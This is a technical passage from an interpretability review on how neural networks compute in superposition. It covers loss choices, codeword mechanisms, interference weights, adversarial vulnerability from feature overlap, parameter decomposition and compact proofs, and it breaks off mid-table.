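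Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to a side effect of the architecture. The network first turned each feature into a fixed random direction in a space of 1,000 dimensions. A residual connection then carried this vector past the neurons and added it to their output. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically overlap by about 0.03, so each output also received about 3 per cent of every other active feature, with a positive or negative sign. The neurons could lower the loss by cancelling these contributions. In effect, their target was not ReLU(x) but

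ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a fixed table of 100 × 100 small numbers that mixes the features.

Bhagat and colleagues trained a plain one-layer network on this target and reproduced the earlier results. They then varied M:

- With M set to zero, the network no longer beat the baseline on sparse inputs.
- With random numbers in M, the advantage returned. It grew with the size of the numbers up to about 0.03, then shrank.
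- When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it, the loss went straight back to the baseline. The mixing had therefore not just helped training find a good solution that would work without it.

They also found that the neurons mostly read and wrote along about 50 directions that M favours. Weights they built by hand from M alone beat the baseline too, but by less than the trained network did. So they could explain where the advantage comes from but not the whole mechanism. Shi and colleagues point out that the published curves come from single runs without error bars. However, the main result does not depend on small differences, because the advantage disappears entirely without the mixing.

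### Why squared error does not reward sharing

It may seem odd that an extra term in the target makes the task easier. Two features and one neuron show how it can. Suppose that only one feature is on at a time, at 1 or −1. The neuron can serve feature 1 alone, or it can read both features and write half of its value to both outputs. At −1, either design is correct. At 1, the errors in the two outputs are:

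| Design | Errors with feature 1 on | Errors with feature 2 on | Sum of squares | Sum of fourth powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron serves feature 1 only | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Neuron serves both | ½, ½ | ½, ½ | 1 | ¼ |

The two designs have the same total squared error. This changes if a third of each feature is added to the other's target. When feature 1 is 1, the correct outputs are then 1 and ⅓, and a shared neuron that writes ⅔ to both is off by only ⅓ on each. Including the new errors at −1, its squared errors add up to ⅔, compared with 4/3 for the neuron that serves one feature, because the spillover from sharing is now part of the correct output. With much stronger mixing, the errors at −1 dominate and the sum rises again, as the loss did in the experiments.

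Without mixing, sharing neurons cannot beat the baseline on inputs with one active feature. The outputs for the 100 features form a table of rank at most 50, and every such table differs from the correct one by at least 50 in total squared error. The baseline achieves this minimum, with an error of 1 for each of the 50 functions it ignores. This argument requires outputs that are weighted sums of neurons without biases, so it doesn't apply to the absolute-value network, whose final ReLU removes negative interference. That network did learn to share neurons under squared error.

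The last column of the table suggests using the fourth power of the error as the loss instead. This penalizes one large error much more than several small ones, so sharing gives a clearly lower loss.

### Fourth powers

In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) removed the residual connection, and with it the mixing, and trained networks of 50 neurons to compute the ReLU of 100 features, with two features active on average. They measured how evenly the error was spread across features by dividing the standard deviation of the per-feature errors by their mean. A network that computes half its features perfectly and ignores the rest scores about 1. Training with squared error gave a score of 0.999. Every higher loss exponent they tried, from 2.5 to 8, gave a score between 0.028 and 0.046, and ten training runs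 from different random starting weights differed by at most 0.003.

The baseline that ignores half the features has 28 times the fourth-power loss of the trained network. A stronger baseline, which adds a constant offset to the outputs it otherwise ignores, has 26 times the loss, and a random network has 56 times. Because the loss raises errors to the fourth power, 28 times the loss corresponds to a typical error only about 2.3 times as large.

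The network does not compute the 100 functions accurately. If a single feature is on at 1, its output is only about 0.81. The lower limit on interference from the previous section also applies, and for 100 features and 50 neurons it puts the typical interference at a tenth of the signal or more. So the other 99 outputs, which should be 0, are typically off by at least 0.08. Small errors of this size make a great difference under one loss and almost none under the other:

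| Total error with one feature on at 1 | Squares | Fourth powers |
|---|---|---|
| Shared network, lower limit | 0.69 | 0.006 |
| Half the features ignored, average | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The shared network has a higher squared error than the one that ignores half its features. It computes all 100 functions only in the sense that it gets none of them badly wrong. This may still suit a larger network, particularly if later layers can remove small errors but can't recover a missing function.

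*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* reports the same contrast in 400 small networks trained by a separate group. After training with squared error, the average squared interference was 19 to 32 times the lower limit, even with the best possible readouts. This is probably because ignored features leave almost no signal, and scaling that signal up to 1 also magnifies everything else. After training with fourth-power error, interference was within 0.02 per cent of the limit, but random directions reach the limit too. The trained networks could tolerate more active features than untrained ones before some feature became impossible to detect with a weighted sum and a cut-off, but this advantage fell from 42 per cent to 18 per cent as the networks got wider.

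### The code behind the hundred functions

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim could largely explain how their network works. Its 5,000 input weights fall into two groups, one near 0.34 and one near −0.02. Each feature has large weights to only five to seven neurons, which they call its codeword, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codewords. When a feature is positive, the neurons in its codeword fire. The output weights work almost exactly like a scaled pseudoinverse of the input weights, the matrix that comes closest to undoing them. The sparse connections between features and neurons resemble the random ones in the theory of pairwise ANDs, though this network's task is to pass on magnitudes.

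The low outputs are consistent with this. Codewords overlap, so an active feature also raises the outputs of features that share neurons with it. Reducing all outputs by about a fifth reduces these errors but introduces a moderate error in the output that should be high.

To test whether codewords identify features, the researchers recorded the activations that one feature produces in its own codeword and moved them to another feature's codeword. They did this for every pair of features with codewords of equal length, and the second feature's output was always the highest. Which output is highest depends on which neurons fire and hardly at all on their exact strengths.

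They then replaced the weights with a formula. Every large input weight gets the same value a, every small one gets the same value b, and the output weights are the pseudoinverse times a constant c. With the trained codewords and the best choice of these three numbers, the loss is 1.13 times that of the trained network. Other combinations show where the remaining difference comes from:

| Input weights | Output weights | Loss relative to the trained network |
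|---|---|---|
| Random codewords, two values | pseudoinverse | 1.90 |
| Evenly distributed codewords with little overlap, two values | pseudoinverse | 1.12 |
| Trained codewords, two values | pseudoinverse | 1.13 |
| Trained codewords, two values | trained freely | 1.06 |
| Trained codewords, each value fitted | pseudoinverse | 1.05 |
| Trained | trained | 1.00 |

Both simplifications reduce performance, and the researchers only partly understand why. Neurons that belong to more codewords have smaller weights, which makes sense if the network reduces the influence of overloaded neurons. This pattern accounts for about two thirds of the variation among the large weights. But when the researchers designed codewords that use every neuron equally often, the best weights still varied nearly as much. They can't explain what purpose the rest of the variation serves, or what the small deviations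 from the pseudoinverse do.

### How much of the network the three numbers explain

This is one of the most complete explanations of a trained network that computes in superposition, so it is a good test of the four criteria for exactness.

Exactness after thresholding doesn't suit the task well, because the correct outputs are magnitudes. A feature on at 0.1 produces an output of about 0.08, which is no larger than the typical interference from another feature on at 1, so no cut-off can reliably tell them apart. A feature at full strength should stand out when few others are on. The test with exchanged codewords supports this, since the correct output was always the highest.

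Whether an explanation is exact within a tolerance depends on what it should match. The trained network misses the correct value by 19 per cent when one feature is on, so the description "this network computes 100 ReLUs" is off by at least that much. The formula with three numbers includes the reduced outputs and should do better. The figure of 1.13 compares the formula's error on the task with the network's. Two networks can make errors of the same size on different inputs, so this figure doesn't measure how closely the formula matches the network. Designed codewords, which the trained network doesn't use, score 1.12, so a description of a different network does slightly better on this measure than the description of the right one.

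Exchanging codewords is a real intervention, and it succeeded every time, but it tests only part of what exactness under intervention requires. It checks which output is highest but not its value, starts from one active feature at a time, and tests the step from neurons to outputs but not from features to neurons. A stricter test would exchange codewords while several features are active and compare all 100 outputs with the formula's predictions.

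The formula is complete in that it gives every weight a value, but the values are slightly wrong. It gives all the large input weights the same value, when they actually vary by about 18 per cent, and this variation improves the network's performance. The formula is a very good idealization, in the sense used earlier. A diagram that only connected features to their codewords would also leave out about 4,450 small negative weights.

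The description is also longer than three numbers because it has to list the codewords, which takes more than 2,000 bits for 100 features. That is still far shorter than a list of 10,000 weights. The codeword list is needed to predict what this particular network does when, for example, features 12 and 57 are on together. It isn't needed to build a network that performs about as well, since any evenly distributed codewords with little overlap will do.

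### A code with rare, complete failures

Gibson (2026), in *Neural networks learn bloom filters*, trained a small network with a similar code on a task with discrete answers. The input is a weighted sum of vectors for a few tokens from a large vocabulary. The network must give those tokens equal probability, whatever their weights, and all other tokens zero probability.

A Bloom filter is a standard data structure for checking whether an item belongs to a set. Each item has a few assigned positions in a row of bits. Adding an item switches its positions on, and the filter reports an item as present if all its positions are on. Suppose item A has positions 1, 2 and 3, item B has 3, 4 and 5, and item C has 2, 3 and 4. If A and B are in the set but C is not, all of C's positions are still on, so the filter wrongly reports C as present. It never misses an item that is in the set.

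The trained network appears to work as follows. Its input weights fall into two groups that assign each token a set of neurons, and its output weights use the same sets. Before the hidden layer, positions that several tokens share have higher values than the others. The hidden layer brings all these values into a narrow range, so each position is simply on or off. On most inputs, the network then gives the correct tokens nearly equal probability. On a few, it gives almost the same probability to a wrong token whose positions all happen to be on. A token with all but one of its positions on receives a smaller but noticeable probability.

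Unlike the fourth-power network, which makes small errors on every input, this network is close to exact after thresholding on nearly all inputs and entirely wrong about one token on the rest. In a standard Bloom filter, such false alarms become exponentially rarer as the number of positions grows. Overlap between tokens is harmful across the whole vocabulary, but when the tokens in a particular input overlap, they switch on fewer positions, which makes a false alarm less likely.

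Gibson's analysis has a gap similar to the one in Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim's. The simplified account explains why false alarms are rare, but it predicts probabilities that are less equal than those the network produces. As in their network, the large weights vary, and it is unclear why. Gibson stresses that this is a toy network and there is no evidence that language models use Bloom filters.

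### Learning to compute ANDs

Trained networks also compute ANDs with shared neurons, but the weights depend on the task. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) trained two-layer networks on formulas made of a limited number of pairwise ANDs. Shi and colleagues report that output channels like those in Adler and Shavit's design could be identified from the signs of the learned weights. *Computation in superposition: two handcrafted models* describes a hand-built network that uses shared neurons for a related task, recognizing valid pairs of first and last names. It reports that a trained network only partly uses the same mechanism.

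Newgas trained networks to make the AND of every pair of 100 features available, with three features on at once. Most of the experiments used 1,000 neurons for the 4,950 pairs. Every neuron had substantial weights from every feature, unlike the sparse random connections in the theory. These weights took only two values, typically 0.1 for about three quarters of the features and −0.25 for the others. Which features got which value looked random.

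The readout for features A and B works much as it does for an untrained layer, adding the neurons whose weights for A and B are equal and subtracting those whose weights differ. With a bias of 0.05 and no other features on, the four kinds of neurons have these outputs:

| Weights for A and B | Only A on | Only B on | Both on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| 0.1, −0.25 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
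| −0.25, 0.1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| −0.25, −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the first and last rows and subtracting the middle two gives 0, 0 and 0.25, and multiplying by 4 gives the AND.

Every neuron contributes to every AND in this network. Training did not separate the ANDs even when there were enough neurons to give each pair its own. Newgas gives two reasons. First, the training included weight decay, a penalty on large weights, which favours spreading a computation over many neurons. Second, by a rough estimate, this dense design has smaller errors because it averages over more of them. The estimated variance is about k²/d, compared with k/(√d log² m) for the sparse design, so the dense design should have lower variance when k is smaller than √d/log² m. In the main experiment, however, this limit is about 1.5 with natural logarithms, and k is 3. The formulas leave out constant factors, so they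 don't show which design is better at that size, and the estimate can't fully explain why training produced the dense one.

With ten or more active features, some networks stopped computing ANDs in the hidden layer. Their output for a pair of features was roughly 0.4 times the number of features in the pair that were on, so about 0, 0.4 or 0.8. If the outputs followed this formula exactly, a threshold of 0.6 would always give the correct AND, even though the formula is a plain weighted sum. The thresholding would then compute the AND, and an explanation that the network computes it would be wrong even if it matched the thresholded outputs exactly.

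Newgas also trained only the readout, with the first layer fixed at random values, and found a similar pattern of readout weights. Learning the two-valued weights instead reduced the loss by only a constant factor. On this task, most of what makes the ANDs readable is already present in a random layer. Every neuron in the layer contributes to each AND, so searching for a small set of connections that implements one would fail.

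## Interference weights: part of the mechanism or noise in it

Interference weights, such as the weight of −2 from feature 3 to the neuron that computes the AND of features 1 and 2, don't correspond to anything in the task the network performs. A circuit diagram would be much simpler without them, so it matters whether they do anything.

The three directions in a plane are again the smallest case. A network that stores three features in two dimensions and then reads them out computes

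h = Wx, followed by x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where the columns of W are the feature directions. Substituting the first step into the second gives ReLU(Ux + b) with U = WᵀW. The entries of U are the effective weights from each input feature to each output, and each one is the dot product of two directions:

| | From feature 1 | From feature 2 | From feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| To output 1 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
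| To output 2 | −0.5 | 1 | −0.5 |
| To output 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1 |

Copying the features takes only the three entries on the diagonal. The other six are by-products of the compression. The nine entries of U can't be set independently because they all depend on the six numbers in W. Changing a single −0.5 to 0 would raise U's rank to 3, but a map through two dimensions has rank at most 2. So a researcher can delete one interference weight on its own in a model of the network, but not in the network itself.

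The same thing happens in a layer that connects one set of features in superposition to another. Suppose a layer should connect only "Texas" to "Austin", with a weight of 1. If the direction for "Kansas" overlaps with the one for "Texas" by 0.1, "Kansas" gets a weight of 0.1 to "Austin". If "Boston" overlaps with "Austin" by 0.1, "Texas" gets a weight of 0.1 to "Boston".

With many intended connections, these by-products add up. If there are m = 1 million features on each side, random directions in d = 10,000 dimensions, and one intended connection per feature, a typical spurious weight is about √m/d, or 0.1. An intended weight of 1 stands out clearly, but one of 0.3 does not. About 2.7 billion of the trillion feature pairs would have a spurious weight of 0.3 or more in size, compared with a million intended connections.

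### Two definitions

Olah and colleagues define interference weights in two ways. In the first, interference is the difference between an effective weight and its ideal value, which is roughly the value training would give it if nothing had to be compressed. In the second, an effective weight is interference if removing it alone lowers the average loss or leaves it unchanged, and real if removing it raises the loss.

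The two definitions agree in the three-direction example. The ideal weights are 1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, so each −0.5 weight is entirely interference under the first definition. Removing the weight from feature 2 to output 1 doesn't change output 1 when feature 1 is off, because the ReLU outputs 0 either way. When features 1 and 2 are both on, removing it raises output 1 from 0.5 to the correct value of 1. Removing the weight therefore lowers the loss, so it is interference under the second definition too.

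The two definitions can disagree when five features form a pentagon. The effective weight is then 0.31 between neighbouring features and −0.81 between the others. Suppose features 1 and 3 never occur together, but features 2 and 3 often do. A network without compression does not need a connection from feature 3 to output 1, and a small penalty on weights would bring it to 0, so the −0.81 is interference under the first definition. But when features 2 and 3 are on, feature 2 wrongly adds 0.31 to output 1, and the −0.81 pushes the sum below zero, where the ReLU removes it. If no bias already does this, deleting the weight raises the loss, so the weight is real under the second definition, even though it is useful only for cancelling another interference weight.

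The definitions also give different kinds of answers. If a weight is 0.8 and its ideal value is 1, the first definition counts the difference of −0.2 as interference, while the second classifies the whole weight as real.

Both require too much computation for large models. The first requires training a matrix with an entry for every pair of features, and the second requires a separate test for every pair. Olah and colleagues work with replacement models that have tens of millions of features, and ten million features already form a hundred trillion ordered pairs.

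### Real and spurious weights of the same size

Olah and colleagues trained a network to pass 100 features through 20 dimensions, with each feature on 2 per cent of the time, so that they could study interference weights where the right answer is known. Only the 100 diagonal weights, out of 10,000 effective weights, belong to the task. They stopped training early because the result then looked more like what Anthropic had seen in a one-layer language model.

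A second network was trained from a different random seed and compared with the first, weight by weight. The real weights were clearly positive in both networks, but the interference weights in one were unrelated to those in the other. After full training, the real weights matched perfectly, while the interference weights became more structured but still didn't match.

In this network, ignoring small weights would remove most of the interference. Interference is harder to separate out in real models. The one-layer language model had a feature for base64, a way of writing data as text, and its sensible and spurious connections to output tokens overlapped in size. Olah and colleagues reproduced this overlap in a second toy model, trained to compute ReLU(Ax + v) for a sparse random matrix A. It had 128 features in 16 dimensions, and only about 200 of its 16,384 effective weights were part of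 the task. The values in A varied between 0 and 1, so many real weights were no larger than the interference. The overlap was hard to produce, and they found no setting in which all the realistic properties remained after full training.

They then tried four cheap ways to rank the weights:

- by size;
- by average effect on the target feature;
- by average effect, with more weight on cases where the target is strongly active;
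- by how often the weight has an effect at all.

A ranking should start with the weights whose removal raises the loss by more than 0.0001. But counting the correctly identified weights treats crucial and marginal ones alike. Olah and colleagues therefore also measured how much of the total benefit to the loss each ranking captured, and found these results much more promising. They call all of this preliminary and ask readers to treat it with low confidence.

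A weight's size is a particularly poor guide when the weight connects features that never occur together. In another variant, the features formed two groups, and only one group was active at a time. The weights between the groups varied more than those within a group, and some were very large and negative. These large negative weights do no harm in training, because the source feature is never active when the target feature should be.

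### A spurious connection in a language model

Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, applied the second definition to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced part of it with a transcoder, a wider and sparser layer trained to imitate the part it replaces. They then multiplied out every path between input tokens, positions, features and output tokens. This gave about 331 million effective weights, more than a hundred times the number of parameters.

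Turner and colleagues give the example of the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", which the model reads in pieces. After the piece "IN", it should predict "E", but the largest weight on the direct path from "IN" to the output favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. Whenever this weight affects a prediction, it makes the prediction worse. Other paths outweigh it, so its effect is small, about a thousand times weaker than that of the most influential weights from "IN". When Turner and colleagues ranked the weights by their effect on the output instead of by size, "utions" dropped out of the top places and "E" came second, behind "T", which follows "IN" more often.

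Helpful and harmful weights occurred at every size. Ranking the weights by their effect on the output separated the two kinds better, but not fully. The most influential weights were almost all helpful, and the strongest of them had at least ten times the effect of any harmful weight. Weights lower in the ranking were a mix of both kinds, and those at the bottom hardly mattered. Removing the 70 per cent with the least effect raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. For comparison, the model's training loss was about 3.3.

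This confirms that a trained language model has interference weights and that many of them can be removed, but too many weights remain for a short circuit diagram. In a random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6 per cent improved the loss on average. Because that figure is near half, it could partly reflect chance, but tens of per cent remained when Turner and colleagues counted only statistically clear cases. They estimate that 90 per cent of the total benefit comes from 2.43 per cent of the weights, which is about 8 million weights, almost three times the model's parameter count. For 99 per cent of the benefit, the number rises to about 45 million.

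These estimates add up the effects of removing weights one at a time, which may not match the effect of removing many at once. Turner and colleagues suspect that the choice of features is the main problem, and that the same model would look sparser if it were described with better features.

### One weight for two features

It would be easier to separate real weights cleanly from interference weights if the compressed network's weights were the sum of one contribution from each circuit, as in *Comp-in-Sup*. Olah and colleagues have come to doubt that trained networks work this way.

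In a simple example, two features that are never on together share one dimension in opposite directions, so h = x₁ − x₂. The network has to double both features. A single weight of 2 is enough, with ReLU(2h) as the first output and ReLU(−2h) as the second. Each feature would also need a weight of 2 if it had the dimension to itself. If these requirements added up, the shared weight would be 4, and both outputs would be twice as large as they should be. The correct weight is closer to the maximum of the two requirements than to their sum.

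In this case, one can still treat the shared weight as a single mechanism that doubles both features. This is less natural when the features are at some other angle, because they share only part of their weights and need different values. Olah and colleagues say their second toy model is such a case. One could not then assume that subtracting one circuit's contribution leaves the others intact. Such sharing would also rule out the most direct use of compressed sensing, a set of methods for recovering a sparse list of numbers from a smaller number of sums, because those methods require linear compression and the compression here may not be linear.

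### Adversarial examples

So far, interference weights look like noise. They don't reduce the loss, apart from the occasional weight that cancels another, and in the toy models they vary with the random seed. However, they do affect the network's outputs, and an attacker may be able to exploit this.

An adversarial example is an input changed slightly so that a network misclassifies it, although a person would still classify it correctly. Interference can be used to construct one. If 1,000 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.1, raising each of them by 0.01 raises the target's readout by 1, as much as turning on the target itself would. Ordinary inputs rarely do this because they activate only a few features at once.

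Elhage and colleagues found that their small networks became more than three times as vulnerable to adversarial attacks as superposition formed, but they hesitated to draw conclusions about real networks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, tested the connection in both directions. They trained 30 networks with 100 features in 20 dimensions, varied how often the features were on, and attacked each network with changes of up to 10 per cent of the average input's length. Vulnerability rose with the number of features per dimension, except for a dip where the features formed opposite pairs. Networks they then trained on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs were more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one pair they compared closely, the ordinary network had about twice as much interference as the robust one.

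Gorton and Lewis's evidence from ResNet18, a real image classifier, is less direct because nobody can set the amount of superposition in such a network. They instead trained sparse autoencoders on versions of the network with different levels of robustness. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of more robust versions better, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition. They could think of no other explanation, but robust training might also simplify activations in ways unrelated to superposition. A strong attack increased the number of active autoencoder features in the last layer from 126 to 351. This fits the idea that attacks work by activating many features, although a weaker attack barely changed the number.

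If interference explains an attack, the feature directions should predict which parts of the input it changes. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, derived this prediction for a network that passes evidence for several classes through a smaller number of dimensions and picks the class with the most evidence. To move the decision from class 1 to class 2 with the smallest change, the attacker should change the evidence for each class i in proportion to

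vᵢ · (v₂ − v₁).

Without superposition, the best attack changes the evidence only for classes 1 and 2. With five classes arranged in a pentagon, it changes the evidence by −0.69 for class 1, 0.69 for class 2, 1.12 for class 3, 0 for class 4 and −1.12 for class 5. The attack therefore mostly changes the evidence for classes 3 and 5, which are irrelevant to the decision between classes 1 and 2.

In trained networks with three times as many classes as dimensions, attacks found by a standard search matched this formula with cosine similarities between 0.92 and 0.97. When the network had a dimension for every class, 1,000 attempts produced no adversarial examples.

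Stevinson and colleagues then tested image classifiers with a narrow layer before the output. They measured how well the overlaps between class directions predicted an attack's effect on the other classes. With ten classes in two dimensions, the correlation was 0.89, but the network classified only 59 per cent of ordinary images correctly, so this is an extreme case. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16, so overlap in the final layer explains little about attacks on that network. The evidence supports Stevinson and colleagues' conclusion that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for adversarial examples, but it doesn't support a stronger claim.

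### Noise that repeats

The same experiments weaken the argument that variation between seeds shows interference weights to be noise. Small networks trained from different seeds arranged independent features differently, and an attack on one network worked on another only 5 per cent of the time. But they arranged strongly correlated features in nearly the same way, and 98 per cent of attacks carried over. In the image classifiers, the overlaps between class directions were also very similar across seeds, with correlations of 0.80 or more. Classes that look alike, such as cats and dogs, had similar directions.

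Olah and colleagues' two-seed comparison used independent features, for which interference should vary most between seeds. Features of real text and images are correlated, so some interference weights probably recur in every network trained on the same data. Comparing two seeds would then wrongly classify those weights as real. However, the image classifiers' similar directions for cats and dogs may be partly useful because the two classes share visual evidence, so some of that overlap may not be interference under either definition.

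Whether interference weights count as noise therefore depends on the range of inputs. On typical training data, a description that omits the weakest ones predicts the outputs almost as well as a full one. But these weights can determine the output when someone chooses an input to exploit them. Olah and colleagues think interference weights probably matter less than real ones for alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the goals its developers intend. They are not fully convinced, though, and suggest that this may be the pivotal question for whether a global analysis of a network's circuits is possible.

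### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition splits the network's weights into parts instead of sorting effective weights into real and spurious ones. In *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set three goals: the parts should sum to the original weights, each input should require as few parts as possible, and each part should be as simple as possible. Their method estimates which parts matter most for an input, runs the network with only those parts, and adjusts them until the output matches the full network's.

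When applied to networks that store features in superposition, this method produced one part per feature, containing that feature's direction. With 40 features in 10 dimensions, the directions were almost exactly right (average cosine similarity 0.996), but the parts were about 6 per cent too small.

In the three-direction example, part 1 contains the direction of feature 1 and zeros elsewhere. With this part alone, the only nonzero effective weight is the 1 from feature 1 to output 1. Adding part 2 introduces a weight of 1 from feature 2 to output 2 and two weights of −0.5 between features 1 and 2. Each interference weight therefore arises from a pair of parts, not from a single part. The three parts account for all nine effective weights, so there is no need to list the interference weights separately.

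The decomposition also correctly identifies which parts the network uses. When only feature 1 is on, removing parts 2 and 3 has no effect, because the ReLU clips their outputs to 0. When features 1 and 2 are on, both of their parts are needed, and together they reproduce the network's outputs of 0.5, including the errors.

A description that includes only the parts for active features works less well when interference gets past the ReLU. In a pentagon without a bias, feature 1 alone adds 0.31 to the outputs of its two neighbours. Removing a neighbour's part removes this error and so changes the output, even though the neighbour's feature is off. The description must then either count that part as used or be only approximate.

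### Parts of a language model

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied the idea to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They split its 24 weight matrices into simple parts, each of which reads one direction in the activations and writes to another. About 10,000 parts remained in use, and the model needed an average of 205 at each position in a text. The parts don't add up exactly to the original matrices, so each original matrix also has a leftover matrix that makes up the difference.

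A part counts as unneeded on an input only if it can be removed, wholly or partly, in any combination with other unneeded parts without changing the output. Only testing the removal of all the unneeded parts at once would be too weak. Someone could invent a separate part for every training text that gives the right output for that text, then add one more part to make the sum correct. Each invented part would pass the weak test on its own text, but the collection would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about the model. The invented parts fail the stricter test because some combinations leave other texts' parts in place, and these disturb the output.

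Nobody can try every combination. An earlier method, stochastic parameter decomposition, sampled combinations at random. Bushnaq and colleagues added a search for the combinations that do the most damage, and trained the parts to withstand them. The model's loss on new text depended on what they kept:

| Weights used | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 |
| All parts, without the leftover | 2.72 |
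| Unneeded parts scaled down at random | 2.84 |
| Only the needed parts | 2.94 to 3.02 |

The range in the last row comes from different rules for deciding which parts are needed. The differences are larger than they look, since the original model had already reached a loss of 2.94 after about 12 per cent of its training.

The results were worse when Bushnaq and colleagues searched for a damaging combination of supposedly unneeded parts. They used the KL divergence to measure how far the output probabilities moved from the original ones. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching and 40.2 after 320, by which point the output had changed completely. The wrong combination of parts that the model doesn't need on an input can therefore still determine its output.

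They would like the parts to be more robust, but not completely robust. In a theoretical toy case, a sufficiently thorough search can always add up the interference in unused circuits until it changes the output, so requiring complete robustness would rule out even a decomposition that seems correct. They think inactive circuits "really are *somewhat* involved in computing the model's outputs", so a description without them is mostly but not completely faithful. They suggest requiring only as much robustness as users need for the changes and inputs that matter to them. This practical rule makes the line between mechanism and noise depend on the user's purpose.

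The boundaries between parts also depend on choices in the method. In the *Ping pong* design, where only one circuit is active at a time, 64 circuits fall into groups of eight that share neurons. The eight matrices in a group add up to another matrix that reads one direction and writes one direction. Looking only for few and simple parts therefore gives no reason to split the model into 64 parts rather than eight. To address this, Bushnaq and colleagues added a penalty for parts that are necessary on many inputs. They are not confident that this is the best choice.

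They also changed what one part writes so that the model would complete any emoticon as a surprised face. This worked, but ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects, and they had picked a task for which the model seemed to have dedicated parts. The parts also don't explain how the model combines them at its nonlinear steps, so accounting for all the weights doesn't yet explain the computation.

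More recent methods mostly try to reduce the computation that decomposition needs or extend it to larger models. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) jointly learns features of the activations and parts of the weights, which improves results on deeper models. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) splits weight matrices into units with few incoming and outgoing connections, and tests this on models up to Qwen3.5-27B. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (Vigouroux and Sharkey, 2026) looks only for the parts that process selected inputs and assigns everything else to one large catch-all part. For CSS code, this took about 7 per cent of the computation of a full decomposition. The catch-all part remains unexplained, so this method gives up the goal of a full account.

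### Proofs that bound what they leave out

Another way to account for every weight is to keep the short explanation and prove a limit on how wrong it can be. A compact proof uses an explanation of a network's mechanism to guarantee a minimum accuracy without running the network on every input. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, using small transformers that output the largest of a few numbers. The explanation can leave out a weight, but the proof must still bound that weight's effect.

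Running the network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but this is the longest proof and requires no understanding of the mechanism. A shorter proof replaces many cases with one worst-case bound, so it guarantees a lower accuracy. Gross and colleagues found that a more faithful understanding of the mechanism led to tighter bounds.

Interference makes the trade-off severe. Suppose a layer stores a million features along random directions in 10,000 dimensions, with ten of them on. We want to prove that a feature that is off never reads above 0.5. Typical interference is only about 0.03, but a proof has to cover the worst case:

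| Facts the proof uses | Numbers it must keep | Guaranteed limit on interference |
|---|---|---|
| All directions have length 1 | 1 | 10 |
| The largest overlap between any two features | 1 | about 0.7 |
| The ten largest overlaps of each feature | 10 million | about 0.45 for a typical feature |

The first proof is useless. The second requires comparing about 500 billion pairs of features to find one number, and it still doesn't get below 0.5. The third works for most features, but it requires ten million separate facts about the directions. Random overlaps follow no pattern, so a proof can only list them or assume the worst case.

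According to Gross and colleagues, a central obstacle is that such structureless errors compound. In a deep network, the bound for one layer becomes the starting point for the next, so a loose bound quickly becomes useless even if the actual errors stay small. A correction layer could stop this by rounding them away, but the proof would first have to show that the errors are always small enough to round correctly.

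## Language models: signs of error correction and traced reasoning steps

A correction layer would stop errors from compounding, but all the correction layers described so far were designed by hand. It is hard to check whether language models compute in superposition at all, because a direct test would have to count the functions a layer computes, and nobody has a list of a language model's true features. Even the main evidence that these models store features in superposition is indirect. Sparse autoencoders find many more interpretable directions than a layer has dimensions. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim knew only of theoretical evidence for computation in superposition. In June 2026 they reported a test of one prediction of the theory, that a network which removes interference should treat feature directions differently from other directions.

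### Where a perturbation starts to matter

In a transformer, each token (a word or part of a word) has its own vector of activations, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A small change to this vector in an early layer has almost no effect on later layers. Researchers call this an activation plateau, and error correction would explain it. For example, the rounding function R from the theory outputs 0 for every input up to 1/3, so changes within that range don't affect its output.

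Rounding would also make the plateau extend further in directions that mix features than along a single feature. R removes a perturbation along one feature unless it is longer than 1/3. A perturbation halfway between two perpendicular features must be longer than 0.47 to have any effect, because only then does it add more than 1/3 to each of them.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim looked for this shape in Gemma-2-9B, an open language model. They rotated the residual stream at layer 2 towards a chosen direction, without changing its length, and measured how far the activations in the second-to-last layer moved. The edge of the plateau is the angle at which this distance, as a median over 30 short pieces of text, passes a threshold. They located the edge for two directions separately and then for mixtures of the two. Let x and y be the amounts of the two directions in a mixture at the edge,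 each as a fraction of the amount needed when that direction acts alone. The researchers fitted the exponent p in

xᵖ + yᵖ = 1.

If p is 2, only the overall size of the perturbation matters, so a mixture works as well as a single direction. If p is higher, an even mixture has to be larger than a single direction to have the same effect, by 6 per cent at p = 2.4, 12 per cent at p = 3, and 41 per cent as p goes to infinity, the limit that corresponds to the function R.

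An exponent of 2 would not allow the kind of correction that superposition needs. The network's response would depend on a weighted sum of squared readouts, and in d dimensions such a sum can favour at most d directions. For the three features in a plane, with equal weights, the squared readouts add up to 1.5 for a perturbation of length 1 in any direction, so the network couldn't respond more strongly to features than to anything else.

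| Directions | How the researchers chose them | Mean exponent | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
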